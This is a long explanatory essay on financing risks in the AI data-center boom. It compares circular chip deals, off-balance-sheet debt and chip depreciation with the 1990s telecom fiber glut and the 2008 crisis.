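| The chipmaker buys shares in the developer | $10 billion investment | |
| The developer pays for computing | | $10 billion revenue |
| The cloud company buys chips | $10 billion revenue | $10 billion capital spending |

The chipmaker and the cloud company now report a combined $20 billion of revenue, although nobody outside the loop has paid anything. If the chips cost $3 billion to make, the chipmaker reports a $7 billion profit, but it has $3 billion less cash than when it started and a stake in the developer instead.

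This arrangement isn't necessarily fraudulent, since the chips exist and the developer uses them. If outside customers pay the developer $12 billion, it can use that money to buy the next round of computing, and the original investment has worked as start-up funding should. If they don't, the chipmaker has to invest again or lose the next sale.

If the developer fails, the chipmaker writes off its $10 billion stake. It made a $7 billion profit earlier, so its net loss is $3 billion, which is what the chips cost to make. The cloud company still owns the chips but has lost the customer it bought them for.

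A chipmaker that owns a stake in an AI developer can also report a profit, without receiving any cash, when the developer's value rises. If new investors pay a price that raises the value of the stake from $10 billion to $15 billion, the chipmaker can report a $5 billion gain. Alphabet and Amazon have reported gains of this kind on their Anthropic stakes.

An outsider cannot easily tell how much the developer would have bought without the investment. ECB Vice-President Boris Vujčić wrote in the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that circular financing was "making intrinsic demand hard to gauge". A lender that counts the chipmaker's revenue and the cloud company's revenue as separate evidence of demand makes the same mistake as counting the $10 billion twice.

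### Why a stake is safer than a loan

If Lucent had bought shares in Winstar instead of lending it money, Winstar would have owed Lucent no interest or repayment. Lucent would still have lost its money if Winstar had failed, but the investment couldn't have caused the failure. OpenAI likewise owes Nvidia nothing on the shares Nvidia buys.

Nvidia can also afford to lose more. In 2025 it had $46.2 billion more cash than debt, and its operating cash flow was more than $50 billion a year. Lucent was lending billions in 2000, when its operating cash flow was only about $300 million. Nvidia's four biggest customers, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, had a combined operating cash flow of $451 billion in 2024. Lucent also sold to large phone companies, but the customers it lent to were quickly spending borrowed money.

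This is a good argument that Nvidia would survive if its customers failed, but it gives less reason to think Nvidia's revenue would hold up. Lucent's sales fell by more than two-thirds, and a similar fall at Nvidia would do far more damage than writing off its stakes in its customers.

In August 2026 Nvidia went beyond buying shares in its customers. It announced a plan with six financial firms, including Apollo, BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for customers buying its chips and building data centers. Nvidia would guarantee up to 25 percent of the value that qualifying projects retain, capped at about $125 billion, according to a critical commentary, 米筐投资's *AI算力巨头正在酝酿的一场危机* (2026). Customers will owe this money to lenders, so the defence that shares need no repayment doesn't apply. The cap is slightly more than Nvidia's quarterly revenue,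 but Nvidia would have to pay when chips had lost much of their value and its sales were probably falling too.

The Federal Reserve found in November that such guarantees could leave chipmakers and hyperscalers far more exposed to a downturn than the liabilities on their balance sheets suggest, according to 第一财经's *美联储重磅报告* (2026).

### Is it more like 2008?

In July 2026 some commentators argued that the dot-com crash was the wrong comparison. *'Subprime data center crisis' could threaten the global economy* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported fears on Wall Street that data center lenders were repeating the mistakes that led to the 2008 financial crisis.

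Before that crisis, banks lent to home buyers with poor credit, known as subprime borrowers, and sold the loans to investors. Banks and brokers pooled thousands of these mortgages into securities, and rating agencies gave many of them the highest grade. Some banks kept mortgage securities in outside vehicles that borrowed short-term to hold long-term assets. When house prices fell, investors refused to renew their loans to these vehicles. In December 2007 Citigroup said it would take $49 billion of such assets back onto its own books to avoid downgrades and fire sales.

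Hyperion resembles those vehicles more than anything Global Crossing did. A separate company owes the debt, and a promise from Meta, the stronger company, supports the debt's rating but may leave Meta bearing the cost. Lenders have also begun to turn data center leases into securities, as they once did with mortgages. Compass Datacenters sold $830 million of these securities in early 2026. The ECB warned that if AI earnings disappoint, the hyperscalers would gradually have to recognize the full debt of the buildout on their balance sheets.

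Similar structures would cause similar losses only if those who ultimately owe the money couldn't pay. Meta is nothing like a subprime borrower. The closest equivalents are AI developers with large losses and neoclouds that depend on a few customers. Microsoft supplied about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. One of CoreWeave's loans runs about two years longer than the average customer contract behind it, so CoreWeave will have to find new customers for those two years or repay the loan some other way.

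The loans would also have to go bad together, which is plausible because so many data centers depend on the same few tenants. A lender in 2006 could at least point out that house prices in different states had seldom fallen at the same time. An investor who owns Beignet and Sopaipilla bonds is exposed to two campuses in different states but only one tenant. Schmedders adds that even without a default, a cut in the tenant's spending plans could lower the value of several investments at once and make lenders reluctant to finance new projects.

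The comparison with 2008 is weakest on how the lenders fund themselves. Some investment banks then had assets worth about 30 times their own capital, so a fall of little more than 3 percent in the value of those assets could wipe out the banks. They also had to constantly renew much of their borrowing. A pension fund that owns a long-dated Beignet bond doesn't have these problems.

AI debt could therefore cause a crisis like 2008 only if much of it were held by lenders that borrow heavily themselves. The Federal Reserve found that junk bond funds, life insurers and private credit vehicles held the riskier portions of data center debt. It also found that the largest American banks had a combined exposure of nearly $1 trillion to big technology companies, data center developers, outside vehicles for AI projects, private credit and utilities. That total includes loans to some of the safest companies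 in the world, so it doesn't measure likely losses. It also doesn't show how much the insurers and private credit vehicles have borrowed from the same banks. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned that this lack of information could make a sell-off worse, because "it is hard to know where risk resides".

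## Whether the capacity will be used before it wears out

Most of the borrowers can repay the debt only if customers pay to use the data centers. Repayment therefore depends on how fast use grows and how long the equipment lasts. The network builders of the 1990s badly overestimated how fast use would grow, but much of what they put in the ground lasted.

### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

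The claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days implied more than twelvefold growth in a year. Dreazen (2002), in *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, traced it to UUNet, an internet carrier that WorldCom owned. The claim appeared in a 1997 white paper that quoted UUNet's chief scientist. The Commerce Department and the FCC then repeated it in official reports, with WorldCom as their only source.

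Andrew Odlyzko, a researcher at AT&T, used simple multiplication to disprove the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. His paper *Internet growth* starts from the end of 1994, when the main American internet links carried about 15 terabytes a month. Doubling every three months would have increased that about 17 million-fold by the end of 2000. Divided among 500 million users, the traffic would have been 1.5 million bits per second each, day and night. Most people had modems that could receive at most 28,000 bits per second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

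Traffic did grow about that fast in 1995 and 1996, when web browsers spread. After that it roughly doubled each year. The estimates below come from Odlyzko's *Bytes and bits* (2002), and the last column applies the UUNet rate to his figure for 1996.

| December | Estimated US traffic, terabytes a month | If it had doubled every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
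| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |
| 2001 | 40,000–70,000 | 470 million |

WorldCom later told Dreazen that the figure referred to the capacity of UUNet's network, which was expanding quickly to meet many orders from internet service providers. Those orders were real, but they reflected how much capacity the providers expected to need rather than how much people used.

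Many engineers at the large carriers knew by the late 1990s that the claim was false. Some told Odlyzko in 2010 that they had kept quiet out of loyalty to colleagues, according to his summary of their replies, *off-topic: summary on Internet traffic growth myths*. The claim also helped them get money for expansion.

### Five hundred times the capacity

A fiber carries data as pulses of laser light. Wavelength-division multiplexing sends many wavelengths down the same strand at once, each with its own stream of data, and separates them at the other end. A carrier can therefore multiply a cable's capacity by changing the equipment at its ends and along the route, without digging up the cable. With 80 wavelengths at 10 gigabits per second each, one strand carries 800 gigabits per second. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003) reports that average American internet traffic in late 2002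 was only about 300 gigabits per second.

Long-distance carriers had about five times as many miles of fiber at the end of 2001 as at the end of 1997, and new equipment could raise the capacity of each strand about a hundredfold. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold. Odlyzko's talk *What caused the telecom crash* puts the growth in demand at about fourfold.

Fourfold looks too low, since internet traffic alone should have grown sixteenfold in four years. But the internet was a small part of the long-distance network in 1997. Projecting his 1997 growth rates forward gives almost exactly the same answer:

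| Use of long-distance networks | Share of capacity, 1997 | Growth per year | Size in 2001 (1997 total = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone calls | 45 | 10% | 66 |
| Private business data lines | 45 | 40% | 173 |
| Internet | 10 | 100% | 160 |
| Total | 100 | | 399 |

A carrier that forecast internet traffic correctly could therefore still have built far too much if it applied the same growth rate to its whole network.

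Prices fell by an average of 65 percent in each of two years, according to Dreazen, to about 12 percent of their starting level. A ten-year contract for a line that could carry nearly 600 calls cost $12 million in 1999 and $1.8 million by mid-2001, according to the Deseret News article *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*.

Extra capacity attracted little extra traffic, at least in the case Odlyzko could measure best. The Swiss academic network SWITCH tripled the capacity of its congested link to the United States in December 1998. Traffic jumped briefly, then went back to roughly doubling each year.

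Estimates of the share of fiber in use range from 5 percent in 2001 to 2.7 percent in 2002. *Everyone's wondering if, and when, the AI bubble will pop* (Smith 2025) reports that 85 to 95 percent was still unused four years after the bust. These figures exaggerate the waste, because most of the cost of a cable is in digging the trench and buying the right to dig it. A carrier that has already dug a trench may as well lay hundreds of cheap strands and connect them later. Some idle capacity is also normal on the strands in use. *Data Networks are Lightly Utilized, and will Stay that Way* (Odlyzko 2003) found that internet backbones ran at only 10 to 15 percent of capacity. The fall in prices is better evidence of overbuilding than the unused strands are.

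### Orders and shortages in 2026

Customers are already paying AI companies, so the companies don't have to rely on a rumor about demand. Cloud companies also report a backlog, which is the value of signed contracts they have not yet fulfilled. *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026) compiles the figures for the quarter to September. AWS is Amazon's cloud business and Azure is Microsoft's.

| | AWS | Microsoft | Google Cloud |
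|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth in a year | 39% | 48% (Azure) | 103% |
| Backlog | $578 billion | $677 billion (all business customers) | $560.8 billion |
| Length of contracts | 6.1 years left on average | 2.3 years on average | Just over 55% due within two years |
| Capacity | Customers take it almost as fast as AWS installs it | Some outside suppliers delivered late | Short of supply |

Google's contracts alone would bring in at least $308 billion over two years, or $154 billion a year. Google Cloud's revenue in the latest quarter was equivalent to $123 billion a year, so it could keep growing without signing another customer, provided it can deliver the capacity and the customers can pay.

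Google Cloud is also profitable, with operating income that tripled in a year to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). But its 103 percent sales growth overstates the rise in rented computing, because Google also sells complete systems built around its own AI chips. These sales were "a meaningful contributor" to growth, Haranas (2026) reported in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*.

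The venture capital firm Redpoint Ventures considers the use of capacity a decisive difference from the telecom boom. Less than 3 percent of fiber was in use then, it says, whereas more than 90 percent of new data center capacity has a customer before construction starts, according to City AM's *Why the AI boom can't be compared to the dotcom bubble*. But this compares actual use of installed fiber with customers' commitments to data centers that haven't been built, and UUNet also had plenty of orders during the telecom boom.

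A glut can follow a shortage. UUNet's chief scientist warned in 1997 that "the capacity crunch is real", and he was right. Odlyzko's correspondents remembered that equipment makers couldn't keep up that year, and that the shortage slowed traffic. The glut came about four years later. The shortages of October 2026 are good evidence that customers want the capacity already built, but weaker evidence that they will want what gets built with the $1.2 trillion of infrastructure spending that analysts forecast for 2027.

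### How much depends on OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's revenue was running at about $24 billion a year in early 2026 and about $50 billion by December. Anthropic's rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to roughly $30 billion by April, according to the research note *The Capex Cycle* (2026), although competitors dispute how Anthropic counts its sales. Growth this fast is very rare, and telecom had nothing comparable.

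But both companies have promised to buy large amounts of computing. dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026) reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September. If that figure is right and the pace continues, Microsoft alone will receive $40 billion a year, or 80 percent of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI's $300 billion contract with Oracle would add $30 billion a year even if it were spread over ten years. Together the two would come to $70 billion a year, not counting what OpenAI pays its staff and other suppliers.

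Anthropic's position is harder to judge. If its commitments account for at least a third of the roughly $1 trillion gap between the European Central Bank's count and the Federal Reserve's, they are more than ten times its annual revenue as of April.

Either company can meet such commitments only if its revenue keeps growing quickly or investors keep supplying cash. OpenAI's two flat months before December are too few to establish a trend, but its contracts would be hard to meet if growth paused for long.

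Microsoft is exposed to this but would survive it. Its filings suggest that OpenAI accounts for about 70 percent of its AI revenue (Corden, 2026, *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*), but the $10 billion payment was only 11 percent of its total revenue for the quarter. Oracle would find it much harder to replace OpenAI.

Eventually the money has to come from people and businesses that find AI worth paying for, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Smith cites a 2025 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that found that 95 percent of companies' AI pilot projects had produced no meaningful results. The models have improved much since then, and it is hard to believe that cloud sales would have grown this fast if customers were getting nothing. But some of those sales are to AI developers spending money from investors, including their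 own suppliers, and other customers may be buying mainly because their competitors are. Whether those customers renew will be better evidence of AI's value to them than their first contracts.

### Meta's spare capacity

Brewer also pointed to Meta's plan to lease out spare computing capacity. The plan seems odd because three months earlier Meta had said that it kept underestimating how much computing it needed.

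The two statements are compatible. Data centers are built in large units, so a company that builds ahead of its needs will sometimes have a surplus for a year or two. Leasing would also give Meta direct revenue from its data centers, which it lacks. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can all rent out capacity they don't use. All three were short of capacity in October, so Meta should have had no trouble finding tenants.

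The less flattering interpretation is that Meta built more than its own products could use because it was afraid of falling behind. The surplus means that Meta would compete with neoclouds for tenants, and that some capacity built for its own use now needs an outside customer, but one company's surplus doesn't prove a general glut.

Leasing out capacity is a sound second business for Meta if tenants pay enough to cover the cost of the chips and the building, but it only limits Meta's losses if they cover just the electricity. It would also do little to protect Meta in an industry-wide slump, because every other company would have spare capacity at the same time.

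### Kimi K3 and cheaper models

Fiber prices fell partly because better equipment let each strand carry more data. A more efficient AI model similarly gets more answers out of each chip. Kimi K3, the inexpensive Chinese model that set off the July sell-off in chip shares, made investors worry that the world would need fewer chips. In his October newsletter, Sharp compared such models with wavelength-division multiplexing. By his rough estimate, the newest Chinese models are about 95 percent as good as the best American ones at a tenth of the price.

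If a price falls by 90 percent, customers have to buy ten times as much for the seller's revenue to stay the same. Fiber traffic kept doubling each year, but prices fell by nearly two-thirds a year, so a carrier with a constant share of the traffic earned about 30 percent less each year.

AI use may respond more strongly to lower prices. A person can read only so many web pages in a day, but a company can set software agents to work on tasks that weren't worth doing at the old price. The results for the quarter after K3's release fit this view, since cloud revenue grew quickly and all three companies were still short of capacity. But they aren't a fair test, because customers had signed many of the contracts before K3 existed.

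A low price also doesn't necessarily mean that a model needs less computing, since Moonshot may be accepting a smaller profit, or none. In that case, customers who switch to K3 still need about as many chips, and a cloud company can rent out the same chips to run K3 instead of an OpenAI model. The developers of the expensive models lose revenue, but the chips stay in use. That is only partly reassuring for the chips' owners, because those developers are among their largest customers and have signed some of their longest contracts.

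### $100 billion of chips over six years or four

When a company buys a machine, it pays at once but spreads the cost over the machine's expected life in its accounts. The part it subtracts from profit each year is depreciation. Suppose a company buys $100 billion of chips, which bring in $30 billion a year after electricity and other running costs:

| | Written off over six years | Written off over four years |
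|---|---|---|
| Depreciation, years 1 to 4 | $16.7 billion a year | $25 billion a year |
| Profit, years 1 to 4 | $13.3 billion a year | $5 billion a year |
| Value in the accounts after year 4 | $33.3 billion | Nothing |

The cash is the same in both columns. But if the chips turn out to be worthless after four years, the company that chose six years has to write off $33.3 billion at once, and it will have overstated its earlier profits.

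A long assumed life raises profits most while spending is still growing, as it was in 2026. If the company buys another $100 billion of chips every year, depreciation in the fourth year is $67 billion with a six-year life and $100 billion with a four-year life. By the sixth year it is $100 billion either way.

Most of the large technology companies depreciate their equipment over five or six years. *The Capex Cycle* reports that the investor Michael Burry thinks leading chips are worth using for only two or three. He estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and that by 2028 this would inflate some companies' profits by 20 percent or more. Others reply that older chips still earn money from less demanding work.

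Depreciation matters more to shareholders than to lenders because it uses no cash. A lender needs to know how much rent the chips will earn before the loan is due.

### What older chips earn

By some estimates, the rent for a leading chip has fallen by around 70 percent since 2023, or about a third a year, as newer chips arrived and supply grew. At that rate, a chip that earns $100 in its first year would earn $67, $44, $30, $20 and $13 over the next five years. More than three-quarters of its six-year income would come in the first three years. If electricity and upkeep cost $15 a year, the owner should switch it off after the fifth year, even if it still works.

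A fall that steep would ruin many borrowers who rent out chips at market prices. The neocloud in the earlier example, which owes its lenders $80 million on $100 million of chips, can easily pay them in the first year. If rents then fall by a third, it takes in $30 million in the second year, even with every chip in use. After $12 million of running costs, it has $18 million left to pay the $21.8 million it owes them that year.

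Fixed-price contracts prevent this for as long as they last, so lenders rely on them heavily. The 70 percent figure is a rough estimate that starts from a time when leading chips were very scarce. Rents may fall more slowly while cloud companies are turning customers away, because customers who can't get new chips will settle for old ones.

AWS's contracts have an average of 6.1 years left, which is longer than many of its chips are likely to stay competitive. Amazon will probably have to buy new chips to fulfill the contracts, so it can't treat the whole backlog as income from equipment it already owns.

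### What would be left

The parts of a data center last for very different lengths of time. BIS researchers assumed that the equipment costs three times as much as the building, so it would account for $75 billion of a $100 billion project. After six years that equipment might be worth almost nothing, while the building could last for decades. *The Capex Cycle* identifies power as the main limit on how fast companies can build, so the grid connection could be the most valuable part. A later owner could install new chips without waiting years for a connection. But in a bust, other failed projects would also free up power, which would make the connection less valuable.

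A lender with a claim on the building and its power supply is therefore safer than one with a claim on the chips, if both lent the same share of the cost. The buyer of a bankrupt data center would get a useful shell but would need to spend most of the original cost again.

Fiber held up better, but not all of it lasted. Laser Focus World reports that operators shut down the first transatlantic fiber cable in 2002 because a single wavelength on a newer cable could carry almost 18 times as much as the entire old cable. Unconnected strands were more useful because a buyer could get them cheaply and add modern equipment when traffic grew enough to need them.

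The same durability made the fiber glut last longer, because unused cable stayed in the ground and could come onto the market whenever prices rose. A glut of chips would shrink if companies stopped buying new ones. If chips last four years and companies had bought them at a steady rate, about a quarter would go out of service each year. The hyperscalers could afford to wait for that and would then face less competition, but lenders to neoclouds would see their collateral lose its value in the meantime.
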